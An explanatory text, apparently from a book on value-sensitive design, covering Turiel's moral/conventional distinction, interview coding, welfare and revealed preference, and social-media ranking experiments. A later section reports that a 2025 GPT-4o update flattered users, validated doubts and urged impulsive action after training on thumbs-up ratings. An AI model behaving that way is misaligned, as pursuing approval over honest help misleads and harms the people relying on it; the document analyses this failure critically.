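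The two criticisms are compatible, because Le Dantec and his co-authors are concerned with how a team learns what matters to people, while Jacobs and Huldtgren are concerned with how it justifies acting on that knowledge. A team that listens to people without starting from a list of values still has to defend its conclusions. It can do this partly by sorting people's answers into moral, conventional and personal ones, but it needs a test for telling them apart.

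### Asking questions drawn from ethical theories

Ethical theory can also be used earlier, in the questions themselves. Kathrin Bednar and Sarah Spiekermann tested this by asking people to analyse digital products from three ethical perspectives. The utilitarian question is what benefits and harms would follow for everyone affected if many people used the product. The question based on duty is which of a person's principles are important enough that everybody should follow them. The question based on virtue is how long-term use might change people's character.

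In her dissertation, Bednar found that ethical perspectives encouraged creative thinking about values, and that participants identified ways widespread use of a product could harm various stakeholders. She takes this as a reason to draw on several ethical theories instead of choosing one. Her results suggest that designers who cannot agree on a theory can still use the theories to widen their search for values. The results do not show which of those values deserve priority, so they address only part of Jacobs and Huldtgren's complaint.

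In their own conclusions, however, the participants remained optimistic about the products they had analysed and largely ignored the critical arguments they had just written down. Bednar calls this a bias in favour of technological innovation. Like the men at the screen who recognised a violation of privacy but accepted the display anyway, these participants could identify a problem without letting it change their judgement. A team should therefore record each harm and what it intends to do about it, and might give the final assessment to people with no stake in the product's success.

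### Elicitation with language models

Requirements engineers now use large language models for parts of this work. According to De Ninno and colleagues, models can draft interview questions, analyse transcripts and simulate stakeholders to generate possible needs. De Ninno and colleagues kept human participants and used a model to interpret what the participants did.

The researchers ran role-playing games, guiding the story while participants played themselves in realistic situations. The players had to make moral choices and explain them to one another, which was meant to bring out values they might not have stated in an interview. The researchers recorded each decision in a table, with the circumstances and reasons behind it. They then gave the tables and a framework from anthropology to GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, and had it write a prose "moral profile" of each player instead of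 a list of values.

To check the profiles, the team wrote new dilemmas on the same subject. The participants answered them, and the model used the profiles to predict their answers. De Ninno and colleagues report that the games produced rich material and that the model could turn it into coherent profiles. It predicted answers better when it was instructed to relate a person's actions to their motives and to what they knew about the subject. The team calls the work a proof of concept and wants researchers to remain involved in the interpretation.

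Such profiles could make local discovery affordable for projects that cannot pay for months of fieldwork. But a choice that the model predicts accurately may still be prejudiced or selfish. The profiles also describe users, so a team would have to invite indirect stakeholders to play as well. Using a model to simulate those stakeholders is riskier. The plaza researchers were surprised that women's concern did not depend on their role, and that people were more troubled by one nearby viewer than by thousands of viewers. A team that relied on simulated passers-by could not know whether it had missed such a finding until it asked real ones.

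## Telling moral values from conventions and preferences

A team can sort people's concerns into moral, conventional and personal ones by adapting the questions that Turiel devised for children in the 1970s. His teacher, Lawrence Kohlberg, held that young children think of a wrong act simply as one that adults punish, and that they learn to separate morality from convention only as they grow up. Turiel suspected that children separate the two much earlier, and he designed his questions to show it.

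### Turiel's questions

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an interview method in which the researcher tells a short story, for example about one child pushing another off a swing, and asks whether this was wrong. If the answer is yes, the researcher asks whether it would still be wrong if the school had no rule against pushing, if the head teacher said that children could do it, or if it happened in another country.

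Turiel took these questions from philosophers who argued that moral requirements apply to everyone in similar circumstances and that no institution can cancel them. He counted a judgement as moral if the child thought the act wrong whatever the rules, the authorities or the place, and as conventional if the child thought a different rule or place would make the act acceptable.

The researcher also asks why the act is wrong, as a check on the other answers. Turiel counted custom, authority, punishment and the need for order as conventional reasons.

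From the mid-1970s to the mid-1980s, many studies found what Turiel had predicted. Children typically said that hitting and stealing would be wrong even without a rule, but that chewing gum in class or calling a teacher by her first name would be fine if the school allowed it. Most children made the distinction by their fourth birthday.

These questions assume that the person thinks something is wrong, which is rarely true in the personal domain. An interviewer can identify a personal matter by asking who should decide it. Asking what people like is less reliable, because someone may dislike both a neighbour's curtains and the neighbour's loud music at night, but will probably agree that only the curtains are the neighbour's own business.

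### Asking why and coding the answers

Friedman and colleagues recommend interviews in which the researcher prepares the main questions but follows up on unexpected answers, often just by asking "Why?" They give the example of an older person who dislikes a video monitoring system. Asked why, the person says the family can know that visitors come, so that they don't worry, but should not know who the visitors are. Asked why again, the person might say that they have a new friend and don't want the family to know: "It's not their business."

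By asking follow-up questions, the interviewer found a conflict between the family's wish to know that the person is well and the person's wish for privacy. An interviewer who had stopped at the initial dislike might have recorded it as a matter of taste.

When the older person says "It's not their business," they are making a moral claim that the family ought not to interfere with their choice of friends by watching. A team can miss this claim because choosing one's friends is a personal matter, and the phrase sounds like a description of the personal domain. The interviewer can separate the moral claim from the personal matter by asking who should decide whom the person sees, and then whether it would be all right for the family to watch if no rule forbade it.

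Direct questions such as "What is privacy?" are less useful, because people cannot explain many of their ideas on request. Friedman and colleagues suggest asking about a hypothetical situation, an everyday event or something the person has just done. Researchers should work out beforehand what would count as a concern about privacy, so that they can recognise one even if the interviewee never uses the word.

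The team then codes the transcripts by assigning each judgement and reason to a category in a written manual. The ten categories from the plaza study can serve as a model. Welfare, fairness, privacy, property and informed consent are moral reasons in Turiel's sense. Social expectations and external sanctions, such as rules or other people's disapproval, are closer to convention. "Personal interests" covers likes, dislikes and indifference, as in "It doesn't really matter to me". The other two categories mostly contain beliefs about facts, for example that the camera does no harm.

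One answer may need several codes. An interviewee in the plaza study objected to recording because nobody had asked for consent, and added that it violated property rights and privacy. Coders also have to record the judgement separately from the reason, because people can give the same kind of reason for opposite judgements. Friedman and colleagues found that social expectations appeared in 24 per cent of the answers in which people accepted the display and in 30 per cent of those in which they objected to it.

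To check that the manual is clear, a second person codes a sample of the interviews independently. Researchers usually measure the agreement between the two coders with Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If two coders agree on 90 per cent of the items and would agree on 50 per cent by chance, kappa is 0.4 ÷ 0.5, or 0.8. In the plaza study a second coder coded a fifth of the interviews, and kappa was 0.92 for judgements and 0.82 for reasons. Both figures are high, so two trained people can apply the manual in the same way, but the categories could still be poor.

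### Three complaints about a home monitor

Suppose an older woman complains that her home monitoring system sends her relatives the name and photograph of everyone who visits. A care worker complains that one of the system's buttons has a non-standard icon, and the woman's son complains that the display is an ugly green. The table gives answers an interviewer might expect.

| Question | Relatives see who visits | Non-standard icon | Ugly colour |
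|---|---|---|---|
| Is it wrong? | Yes | Yes, for this kind of device | No, just unpleasant |
| What if no rule or law forbade it? | Still wrong | Fine | No rule needed |
| What if an authority allowed it? | Still wrong | Fine, if the standards body changed the icon | Nobody's permission needed |
| What about another country? | Still wrong | Fine, if devices there use this icon | Same answer |
| Why does it matter? | She has a right to keep her friendships private | Carers expect the usual symbol | He dislikes green |
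| Who should decide? | The woman | Whoever sets the standard | Whoever lives with the display |
| Classification | Moral value: privacy | Convention | Personal preference |

Each classification suggests a different remedy. The team could stop the system from identifying visitors unless the woman chooses to share their names. It could replace the icon with the standard one and add a colour setting.

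The interviewer must distinguish the woman's own consent from an authority's permission. She might say that the reports would be fine if she had agreed to them, but this would not make her complaint conventional, because relatives who look at information she has chosen to share are not intruding on her. The interviewer should instead ask whether the reports would be acceptable if the manufacturer or her daughter allowed them and she did not.

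The icon becomes a mixed case if the symbol that usually means "call for help" silences the alarm on this device. A carer who works in many homes might press it for help after the woman has fallen. The carer would still say that the symbol could have meant something else if everyone had agreed, so the complaint is conventional by Turiel's questions. But the carer would also say, if the interviewer asked, that someone could get hurt as things are.

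The psychologist Edward Royzman and his colleagues distinguish acts that would be harmful whatever people agreed, such as torturing a puppy, from harms that depend on arrangements people could change. The icon could cause harm of the second kind. That matters to a theory of morality, but it does not make the icon any safer, because the carer works under the arrangements that exist now. The team should record the icon as a convention that protects the woman's welfare, and give it the priority of a safety problem.

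### Adolescents who see nothing wrong in copying

Sometimes people see no moral issue where others see a serious one. In 1997 Friedman reported two studies in which she interviewed 64 adolescents, 32 about copying computer programs and 32 about opening other people's files. In a later summary, Friedman and colleagues wrote that the adolescents were less likely to accept copying when the number of copies rose from one to many. If they had seen copying as purely personal, like the choice of a screen colour, the number should have made no difference. Those who accepted one copy but not many presumably saw some harm or unfairness in copying but thought a single copy too trivial to matter.

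In *Software Piracy among Technology Education Students*, Teston (2008) drew on Friedman's questions to survey 237 seventh-grade students at three suburban schools. Only 9.7 per cent approved of stealing a bicycle, but 52.3 per cent approved of copying a game CD for a friend. Teston notes that Friedman had found a similar difference between physical property and software among older adolescents.

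The students also rated the importance of possible reasons from 0 to 4. Those who approved of copying gave high ratings to the ideas that everyone does it (2.98), that the issue is unimportant (2.90) and that nobody suffers (2.69). Those who disapproved gave their highest ratings to the law (3.61), followed by the lack of any right to copy (3.29) and the makers' loss of payment (2.94).

Students who copied software could still respect property. Among those who had copied CDs for someone else, 89.3 per cent disapproved of taking the bicycle. Unlike a stolen bicycle, a copied program remains with its owner. Many of these students may have accepted the ordinary rule against harming owners but not seen copying as harming them.

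The two sides differed much more over whether copying harmed anyone than over whether software was public property. About 54 per cent of students on each side thought it was public property, so beliefs about ownership do not explain the disagreement.

The students who disapproved are also harder to classify than they seem. Their most important reason was the law, which Turiel would count as conventional. Teston's study, based on Kohlberg's theory, did not include Turiel's question about whether copying would be wrong without a law, so some of these students may have seen copying as only a breach of the rules.

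If users see nothing wrong with opening a colleague's files, a designer should ask what they believe about the files. They may think that the owner meant to share them, or that nobody would mind. The design can correct such mistakes, for example by showing who owns a file and whether they have shared it. But even if every user were willing to open the files, the team would still need to ask the owners.

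### Offences without victims

Turiel's theory implies that people will treat an act as a moral matter only if it involves harm, injustice or a violation of rights. The anthropologist Richard Shweder and his colleagues challenged this in 1987 with interviews in the Indian temple city of Bhubaneswar and in Chicago. In one story they used, an eldest son has his hair cut and eats chicken the day after his father's death. The Americans saw nothing wrong with this, but the Hindu participants considered it a serious offence, and their answers fit the pattern for moral violations.

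Turiel and his colleagues Melanie Killen and Charles Helwig replied that the two groups disagreed about facts. The Hindu participants believed that the son's meal would prevent his father's soul from receiving salvation. Anyone who believes this would see the meal as harming the father, so the judgement fits Turiel's theory.

Jonathan Haidt, Silvia Koller and Maria Dias (1993) tried to rule out this reply by asking participants whether an act hurt anyone. Their stories described offensive but apparently harmless acts, such as a family eating its pet dog after a car had killed it. The researchers also asked whether anyone should stop or punish the person, and whether the custom would be wrong in a country where it was common. Participants in Recife, a poor city in northern Brazil, were more likely to treat such acts as moral offences than participants in Philadelphia. In both cities, and in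 the wealthier Brazilian city of Porto Alegre, people of lower social and economic status did so more often than people of higher status, and status made more difference than city.

Psychologists in Turiel's tradition, known as domain theorists, object to Haidt's question about punishment because schools also punish children for breaking conventions. Haidt and his colleagues also did not ask whether an authority could make the act acceptable. Renatas Berniūnas and his colleagues addressed both problems in studies of Mongolian and Chinese participants, published in 2016 and 2020. They asked about harm and kept close to Turiel's questions. Many acts that the participants called harmless still produced the moral pattern. This is stronger evidence against Turiel than Haidt's, though it comes from only two studies.

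Other experiments show how easily researchers can misjudge what participants consider harmless. Shaun Nichols told participants about a dinner guest who spits in his glass before drinking from it. They tended to think this wrong even if the host allowed it, which Nichols attributed to disgust. When Royzman and his colleagues repeated the experiment, they asked whether the guest's action had a bad effect on anyone, and 71 per cent said that it affected the other guests. Those who saw harm were also more likely to think the action wrong even with the host's permission.

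A design team can mistake a moral objection for a matter of custom. Suppose a resident objects to a camera that faces a household shrine, although the camera never records a person. If the team asks who would be affected and how, the resident may say that the camera insults the dead. The team doesn't have to share this belief to understand that the resident is describing a wrong done to someone, and that a house rule allowing the camera would not make it right.

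### Harms that people accept

In *Harm, Affect, and the Moral/Conventional Distinction*, Kelly, Stich and colleagues (2007) tested the theory by asking whether people always treat harmful acts as wrong regardless of time, place and authority. Earlier researchers had relied almost entirely on playground offences such as pulling hair, even when interviewing imprisoned murderers.

Kelly and colleagues recruited 1,635 adults online and gave each of them two versions of a story. In one of the stories, a ship's officer whips a sailor for being drunk on duty. Many participants said the whipping was acceptable if it happened 300 years ago but not if it happened in 2004. Eleven per cent said slavery was acceptable in ancient Greece and Rome, compared with 7 per cent for the American South.

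Six of the stories tested the effect of authority. The table shows what percentage of participants said that the act was "OK".

| Harmful act | When authorities permit it | When authorities prohibit it |
|---|---|---|
| Abusing commandos in training | 58 | 9 |
| Hitting | 52 | 14 |
| Spanking a disruptive pupil | 44 | 5 |
| Whipping | 22 | 6 |
| Abusing prisoners | 15 | 1 |
| Pulling hair | 14 | 4 |

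Kelly and colleagues conclude that there are grounds for scepticism about all the main claims of Turiel's school. Their results show that many adults let authorities influence their judgements about harm, but they are less damaging to Turiel than the gaps between the columns suggest. A sergeant who abuses trainees against orders also disobeys his superiors, so participants had an additional reason to condemn him. The better test is how many people accept the act when authorities permit it, and in four of the six stories most people still rejected it.

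Two of the stories also offered a justification for the harm. In one, most people in the military believed the rough training was helpful, and in the other, the pupil had repeatedly hit other children. Turiel and his colleagues had defined the clearest moral cases as those without strong conflicting concerns, so neither story qualifies. Which version people read first also affected their answers to most of the stories, and Kelly and colleagues say it is unclear how to interpret this.

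Philosophers who defend the distinction point out that 89 per cent of participants condemned even ancient slavery. They add that a person may believe slavery was wrong and still excuse an ancient slave owner who grew up among people who saw nothing wrong with it. This reasonably explains the small difference between the two slavery figures, but it is less convincing for the training story, in which a majority accepted abuse in modern times.

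The dispute continued in 2015, when Daniel Fessler and colleagues reported that people in seven societies judged harmful acts less severely if they had happened long ago or far away. Jared Piazza and Paulo Sousa replied that this does not hold when injustice is involved, and Fessler's group answered that Piazza and Sousa had misunderstood the original claim.

Harms in system design often have a purpose, which makes them more like the harm in the training story than the one in the playground. The relatives in the monitoring example want to know that the woman is safe, so some people will say the reports are fine if the law or a care agency permits them. The interviewer should ask these people whether they are relying on the permission itself or on the benefit to her safety. Someone concerned for her safety may still believe she has a right to privacy and prefer a system that detects falls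 without identifying her visitors.

### Using the answers in design

Edouard Machery and Stephen Stich reviewed this research for the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy and doubt that any version of the test reliably identifies moral judgements. Stich also worked on the 2007 study. Machery and Stich point out that philosophers spent decades trying to define morality without reaching agreement, and that Turiel adopted some of the philosophers' disputed proposals without settling the dispute.

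Victor Kumar defends Turiel by comparing moral judgement to a natural substance such as gold. Chemists began with obvious samples, found properties that the samples shared, and used those to define gold. Psychologists could likewise begin with obvious moral judgements, find that people regard the acts as wrong whatever the rules, authorities or place, and define moral judgement by these features. The defence works only if the features usually occur together, though Kumar accepts some exceptions. Machery and Stich consider it an open question whether the features usually do, because exceptions become common when researchers study acts other than playground misbehaviour.

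Royzman and two colleagues suggest that some exceptions result from poor reasoning about hypothetical cases. They found that people who scored low on a test of reflective thinking were more likely to say that wearing pyjamas to work would be wrong even in a culture where everyone had agreed to it. They speculated that this could explain the answers of Haidt's poorer participants. Machery and Stich advise scepticism because Royzman's team could have compared richer and poorer people directly but did not. Whatever the explanation, an interviewer should check that people have understood the question. "Imagine that your care agency dropped this rule tomorrow" is easier to follow than a question about rules in general.

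There is also evidence that the children in the early studies were partly responding to how serious an offence seemed. When Elizabeth Fitton and Ann Dowker compared moral and conventional offences that children considered equally serious, the children did not distinguish between them. A team should therefore not assume that the angriest complaint is the moral one.

Turiel's questions test only whether a judgement is about morality rather than, say, etiquette. Even a perfect test of this would not show that the judgement is right. The philosopher William Frankena separated these two meanings of "moral". The first is the opposite of "non-moral", and the second is the opposite of "immoral".

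Suppose the relatives in the monitoring example believe that a widow should not receive male visitors. They might say that such visits are wrong in every country, whatever the law, because they dishonour her late husband. Their objection would count as moral under Turiel's questions, and the visitor reports would help them act on it. The team should still refuse to design the system for that purpose, because the woman is an adult and entitled to choose her own friends. The interview, like the plaza survey, cannot provide that argument.

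A team can still use the answers to judge which remedies people will accept, without deciding whether psychologists have found the true boundary of morality. If the woman says that the reports would be wrong even if they were legal, a notice that they are legal will probably not satisfy her.

A team that treats a preference as a moral claim may waste some time investigating it, but one that treats a moral claim as a preference may leave a person exposed to harm. So it makes sense to investigate any complaint that fits the moral pattern, and to ask who could get hurt before setting aside the others. The care worker complained only about a standard, and the danger to the woman emerged when the interviewer asked who could get hurt.

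## Designing for welfare when people's choices mislead

To judge who could get hurt, a team needs some idea of what makes a person's life go better or worse. Many economists and software companies assume that people are better off when they get what they prefer, and that their choices show what they prefer. Economists call a preference inferred from choices a revealed preference. If a viewer opens one video and scrolls past another, a company that makes these assumptions counts the first as better for that viewer.

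Designers have good reasons to like this view. Choices are easy to measure because platforms already record them. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) reports that Twitter's ranking algorithm in April 2023 predicted ten kinds of engagement, such as retweeting, replying or lingering on a post for at least two minutes. The view also respects people, since it spares designers from deciding whether opera is better for someone than football.

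The view combines the claim that people's choices show what they prefer with the claim that a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what they prefer. However, philosophers and economists have found counterexamples to both.

### Preferences that do not serve the person

People often base their choices on mistaken beliefs. The older woman with the home monitor might agree to the visitor reports because she thinks only her doctor reads them. Her agreement is sincere, but it does not show that she wants what she will actually get.

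Preferences can also adapt to poor options. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Jon Elster compared this to the fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Martha Nussbaum described a severe case in *Women and Human Development* (2000). Women in a dry part of Andhra Pradesh, India, were badly malnourished and had no reliable supply of clean water, but they apparently felt no anger about this until a government programme made them think about their situation. A satisfaction survey before the programme might have found few complaints. Similarly, blind employees who have only used software that barely works with a screen reader may give it a good rating.

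Amartya Sen pointed out in *Rational Fools* (1977) that people sometimes choose out of commitment, even if the choice leaves them worse off. Suppose the woman's daughter gets up for every alert at night because she feels she must. In the log she looks highly engaged, but she is losing sleep. Her choice may be admirable, but it is poor evidence that the alerts are good for her.

Some desires are not about the person's own life. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit describes someone who meets a seriously ill stranger, strongly hopes for a cure and never hears of the stranger again. If the stranger recovers, the desire is fulfilled, but it is hard to see how the person who had it is better off. Defenders of the preference view can reply that only preferences about one's own life count towards welfare. That restriction would also exclude wishes about what other people should get, which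 are a matter of justice.

The usual solution is to count informed preferences. The economist John Harsanyi proposed counting what people would prefer if they had all the relevant facts, reasoned carefully and were in a fit state of mind to choose. This deals well with mistaken beliefs but helps less with the daughter, who may know all the facts and still get up. It also loses much of what designers liked about preferences, because they can't look up in a log what a fully informed person would have chosen.

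Other theories of welfare do not start from preferences. Hedonists hold that welfare is pleasure and freedom from suffering. Robert Nozick objected by imagining a machine that gives people any experiences they like while they float in a tank. Many would refuse to plug in, which suggests they care about more than how their lives feel. Objective-list theorists hold that things such as health, knowledge and friendship are good for people whether or not they want them. Their view easily explains why the women in Andhra Pradesh were badly off, but somebody has to draw up the list, and people may reject what is on it.

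A hedonist would measure a video platform's effect on welfare by asking about viewers' moods, while an objective-list theorist would ask whether they had slept or learned anything.

Daniel Hausman suggests a way to work without settling the dispute. In *Preference, Value, Choice, and Welfare* (2012), he denies that welfare consists in satisfying preferences but argues that preferences can be good evidence of it, provided that people are trying to benefit themselves, know the relevant facts and judge well. A designer can check these conditions case by case. People choosing a screen colour usually meet them, since they care about their own comfort, can see the colour and can change it back. Someone deciding at one in the morning whether to watch another video may not meet them, since they may know little about the video and may have meant to be asleep by then.

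### Two videos

Suppose a platform shows each of two videos 100 times. Viewers open video A 30 times and later judge 10 of those viewings worthwhile. They open video B 20 times and later judge 16 worthwhile.

| Objective | Video A | Video B | Selects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most openings per 100 showings | 30 | 20 | A |
| Most worthwhile judgements per 100 showings | 10 | 16 | B |
| Highest share of openings judged worthwhile | 33% | 80% | B |
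| Fewest openings not judged worthwhile | 20 | 4 | B |

A system that maximises openings will promote A, although two-thirds of the people who opened it did not think it worth their time. The platform could instead combine the two signals and give each worthwhile judgement a weight, w:

score = openings + w × worthwhile judgements

Video A then scores 30 + 10w and video B scores 20 + 16w, so B ranks higher only if w is greater than about 1.7. If the platform weights the two equally (w = 1), A still ranks higher, by 40 to 36. A company can therefore add a survey question to its formula and still recommend the same videos.

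The share of openings judged worthwhile has a different weakness, because it ignores how many viewers a programme serves. A lecture that only two people open, and both judge worthwhile, scores 100 per cent and beats B, which serves 16. Counting worthwhile judgements per showing avoids this but still gives every such judgement equal weight, even though some viewers may call a documentary worthwhile because it sounds more respectable than a comedy.

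### What Twitter users said they wanted

Milli and colleagues tested whether people's engagement differs from their considered judgement. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American Twitter users, who installed a browser extension. The extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm had selected for each user and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The users read both sets in random order and answered questions about each tweet, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

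Overall, users liked the algorithm's tweets slightly better than the recent ones (by 0.06 standard deviations), but they liked its political tweets less (by 0.18). Twitter's own experiments had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site. So clicks were a fair but weak guide to what people wanted across all tweets, and a misleading guide for political tweets.

The algorithm's tweets also expressed more anger (0.47 standard deviations) and left readers feeling worse about their political opponents (0.17). Readers reported more anger, sadness and anxiety after reading them, but also slightly more happiness.

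Milli and colleagues then re-ranked each user's roughly twenty tweets by what the user had said about them. The new selection contained less anger, partisanship and hostility between political camps, but it was less partisan almost entirely because it had fewer tweets from the reader's opponents. It also contained less hostility towards the reader's own side, but about as much towards the other side. Ranking by people's considered judgements may therefore suit them and still do little for public debate. A variant that broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets avoided most of this problem.

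The researchers could choose from only about twenty tweets per person, half of which the engagement algorithm had already selected. A platform with millions of posts might find civil ones from the other side that people would welcome.

### Platforms that users would pay to close

A person's choices can be a misleading guide to their welfare even when they know the facts and choose for their own benefit, because other people's choices may have made the alternative worse. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2024) studied this by asking more than 1,000 American college students how much money they would need to deactivate TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. The students had a reason to answer honestly because the researchers might later make them a real offer and hold them to their answers.

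The researchers then changed what everyone else would do. The table gives the average answers of people who used each platform.

| Situation | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| The student leaves and others stay | Needs $55 | Needs $47 |
| The student leaves after other participants are offered money to leave | Needs $39 | Needs $37 |
| All participating students at the university leave together | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

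Sixty per cent of TikTok users and 46 per cent of Instagram users would pay to have everyone leave, themselves included. Bursztyn and colleagues call this a product market trap, in which people use a product that they would prefer did not exist. They express the gap between the two ways of valuing a platform as follows:

value of using it while others do = value of its existing at all − value of being a non-user while others use it

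For TikTok, the averages give 55 = −24 − (−79). Taken at face value, they imply that being left out for four weeks is as bad for the average user as losing $79. The same calculation for Instagram gives $53.

*Product market traps in social media* (2026), a policy brief on the experiment, reports that 83 per cent of students who did not use TikTok would also pay for its removal. Among users who wanted a platform gone, 40 per cent on TikTok and 76 per cent on Instagram gave fear of missing out as their main reason for staying. When the researchers repeated the experiment with map applications, students valued these positively even when everyone would lose them. A general dislike of technology companies therefore does not explain the result.

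It is clearer that the trap exists than how large it is. Only about half of those who started the surveys agreed to take part in the deactivation study. When the researchers asked directly, 33 per cent of TikTok users said they would rather live in a world without it, far fewer than the 60 per cent who would pay. Among Instagram users, more said so (57 per cent) than would pay (46 per cent).

People in this position can already leave but would be worse off if they did, so a time limit or an easier way to close an account does little for them. Bursztyn and colleagues think it is best to target features that make people afraid of being left out. One example in the 2024 paper is that iPhones display messages from Android phones in green bubbles, which makes it obvious who does not own an iPhone. A design team could decide not to build such a feature even if it would raise sales.

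### Feeds ranked by stated values

Researchers have also built feeds that rank posts by what people say they value. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues, 2025) used the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list of 19 basic values, such as caring, achievement and tradition. A language model estimated how strongly each post in a person's Twitter feed expressed each value, and the system re-ranked the posts accordingly.

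In the first experiment, 141 people filled in a questionnaire about their values. They then saw two versions of their Twitter feed side by side, one ranked by Twitter and the other by a value they held strongly, and tried to identify the one ranked by that value. They succeeded in 76.1 per cent of trials, where guessing would have given 50 per cent. In the second experiment, 250 people set the values themselves with sliders, and the rate fell to 63.4 per cent. People found it harder to recognise the feed ranked by their values when they had moved several sliders.

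This shows that users can see the sliders' effect, but not that the new feed left anyone better off, because nobody used it day to day. *Alexandria* (Kolluri, Su and colleagues, 2025) describes a related browser tool that offers far more choice, letting people re-rank their feeds by any of 78 values. It concludes that users' needs are diverse enough to require a library of that size. Offering more values may suit more people, but the slider experiment suggests that anyone who combines many of them will struggle to tell whether the system is doing what they asked.

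*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Tan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) gives a reason to expect such trouble. It argues that people may hold values they cannot measure against one another, whereas a ranking formula has to put every value on one scale.

Researchers chose the goal in a longer and much larger experiment. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, changed the Facebook, Reddit and X feeds of desktop users for up to six months around the 2024 American presidential election. They randomly assigned 9,386 people to the ordinary feeds or to one of five alternatives. For example, one alternative promoted compassionate and reasoned posts and demoted insults and outrage, and another added news from reliable sources.

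Together, the five alternatives reduced hostility between supporters of the two parties by 0.027 standard deviations. This effect is small, but it offsets about two and a half years of the average rise in the United States. Use of Facebook and Reddit fell by less than half a minute a day, while use of X rose by about a third of a minute. Participants reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms (0.038 standard deviations), and the researchers found no effect on well-being.

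The experiment could not change feeds on phones, where most people mainly use social media, so the same changes might have larger effects if a platform made them. Even so, the results suggest that a feed that is better for society is not necessarily better for the person reading it. Of the two alternatives that participants liked least, one added news and the other added posts that challenged political stereotypes. The one that added news was also among the best at reducing hostility.

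Time on a platform is a poor measure of harm, though several of these projects track it. In *SwitchTube* (2026), YouTube users rated a mode for focused viewing above a mode for exploring on satisfaction and sense of control, yet spent somewhat longer in the focused mode (a median of 145 minutes against 117). *Before You Scroll Again* (2026) reports that people's regret after using social media depended about twice as strongly on how far they had gone beyond what they intended as on how long they had spent. Ten unplanned minutes before a deadline may be worse for someone than an hour of planned viewing.

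### Models trained on people's ratings

Developers of language models face the same problem when they use people's ratings to train them. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT, that flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy, which Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes as the single-minded pursuit of human approval. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days after its release.

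OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. In reinforcement learning, the developer scores a model's answers and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a score based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened the main score, which had limited flattery.

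Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. But most automated tests looked good, and a small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it, so OpenAI released it. The company later called this the wrong decision. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Like someone who has just opened video A, the trial users could say whether an answer pleased them but did not yet know how following it would turn out.

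This is the company's own early assessment, in which it blamed a combination of changes, so the thumbs-up data may not have been the main cause. In a comment quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, Ryan Lowe, who used to work at OpenAI, called it risky to include thumbs-up data at all, because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong.

Tan and colleagues think that better feedback would not be enough, because preferences are the wrong target for an AI system. They point out that people construct preferences from reasons and values, and that a person's preferences change over time and conflict between situations. They also question a formula that researchers commonly use to infer what people want from what they do:

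P(c) ∝ exp(β × E[U(c)])

Here P(c) is the probability that a person makes choice c, E[U(c)] is how good they expect its results to be, and β is how reliably they choose the better option. Suppose viewers who must choose between videos A and B pick them in the ratio 30 to 20. The formula then gives β × (U(A) − U(B)) = ln(1.5), or about 0.41. This means A is the better video if β is positive, but B is better if β is negative, which happens when people tend to choose what is worse for them.

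Nobody thinks people are that perverse in general, but Tan and colleagues cite a proof by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann that researchers cannot rule it out from behaviour alone, even if they favour simpler explanations. Researchers therefore need an outside assumption about when people choose badly, which they cannot get by collecting more clicks.

Tan and colleagues argue that AI systems should follow standards that suit their role, and that everyone with a stake in the system should negotiate and agree on those standards. For a general-purpose chatbot, the standard is that of a good assistant, who tells people when their plan is bad. The flattering model therefore failed this standard, no matter how many people liked it.

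Defenders of preferences can reply that this criticism defines the term too narrowly. Stuart Russell, in *Human Compatible* (2019), uses "preferences" for everything a person cares about, including the distant future, and treats behaviour only as evidence of those preferences. Most people who ask for advice would presumably prefer it to be honest, so on this reading OpenAI chose the right goal but measured it badly. Defenders who reply this way may be able to keep their theory, but they can no longer claim that a platform can read people's preferences directly from their clicks.

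Another reply is that someone has to set the standards. People who negotiate over how an assistant should behave are expressing preferences about it, and a company that sets the standards alone may choose ones that suit the company.

A team can test a system against a written standard before release, a practical advantage that neither reply removes. OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy explicitly, but the company's pre-launch checks did not include a test for it. OpenAI has since promised to add one and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when users' ratings look good.

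Developers can also try to improve the judgements they collect. Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, asked 21 people to judge whether a simulated character picking apples among other people's orchards was behaving respectfully, and nine others to judge dilemmas about self-driving cars. A language model suggested which features each person seemed to be relying on and which others they might consider. The system then predicted people's later judgements 9 to 12 per cent more accurately than a version without the reflective dialogue. This is a modest step towards informed preferences, though people can still be mistaken after reflection.

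### The charge of paternalism

A designer who, for people's own good, disregards what they click on may be accused of paternalism. Adults are entitled to waste an evening, and a company that decides which pleasures are worthwhile may just be imposing its employees' tastes on users.

The charge is weaker against a platform that relies on people's own later judgements. The platform has to put the videos in some order, and ranking by clicks is as much the company's decision as ranking by what viewers said the next day. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein make a similar argument in *Nudge* (2008). They would arrange options to make people better off, as judged by themselves, and leave every option open.

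The economist Robert Sugden objects that this assumes a rational self underneath the mistakes, whose preferences are the real ones. It is not obvious why a viewer's judgement at breakfast should overrule the choice they made at one in the morning. The judgement at breakfast may come from guilt, or from a wish to seem serious. This is a good objection to treating considered judgements as infallible, but designers don't have to treat them that way. The platform can ask people in advance which of their wishes it should act on, and let them change their minds.

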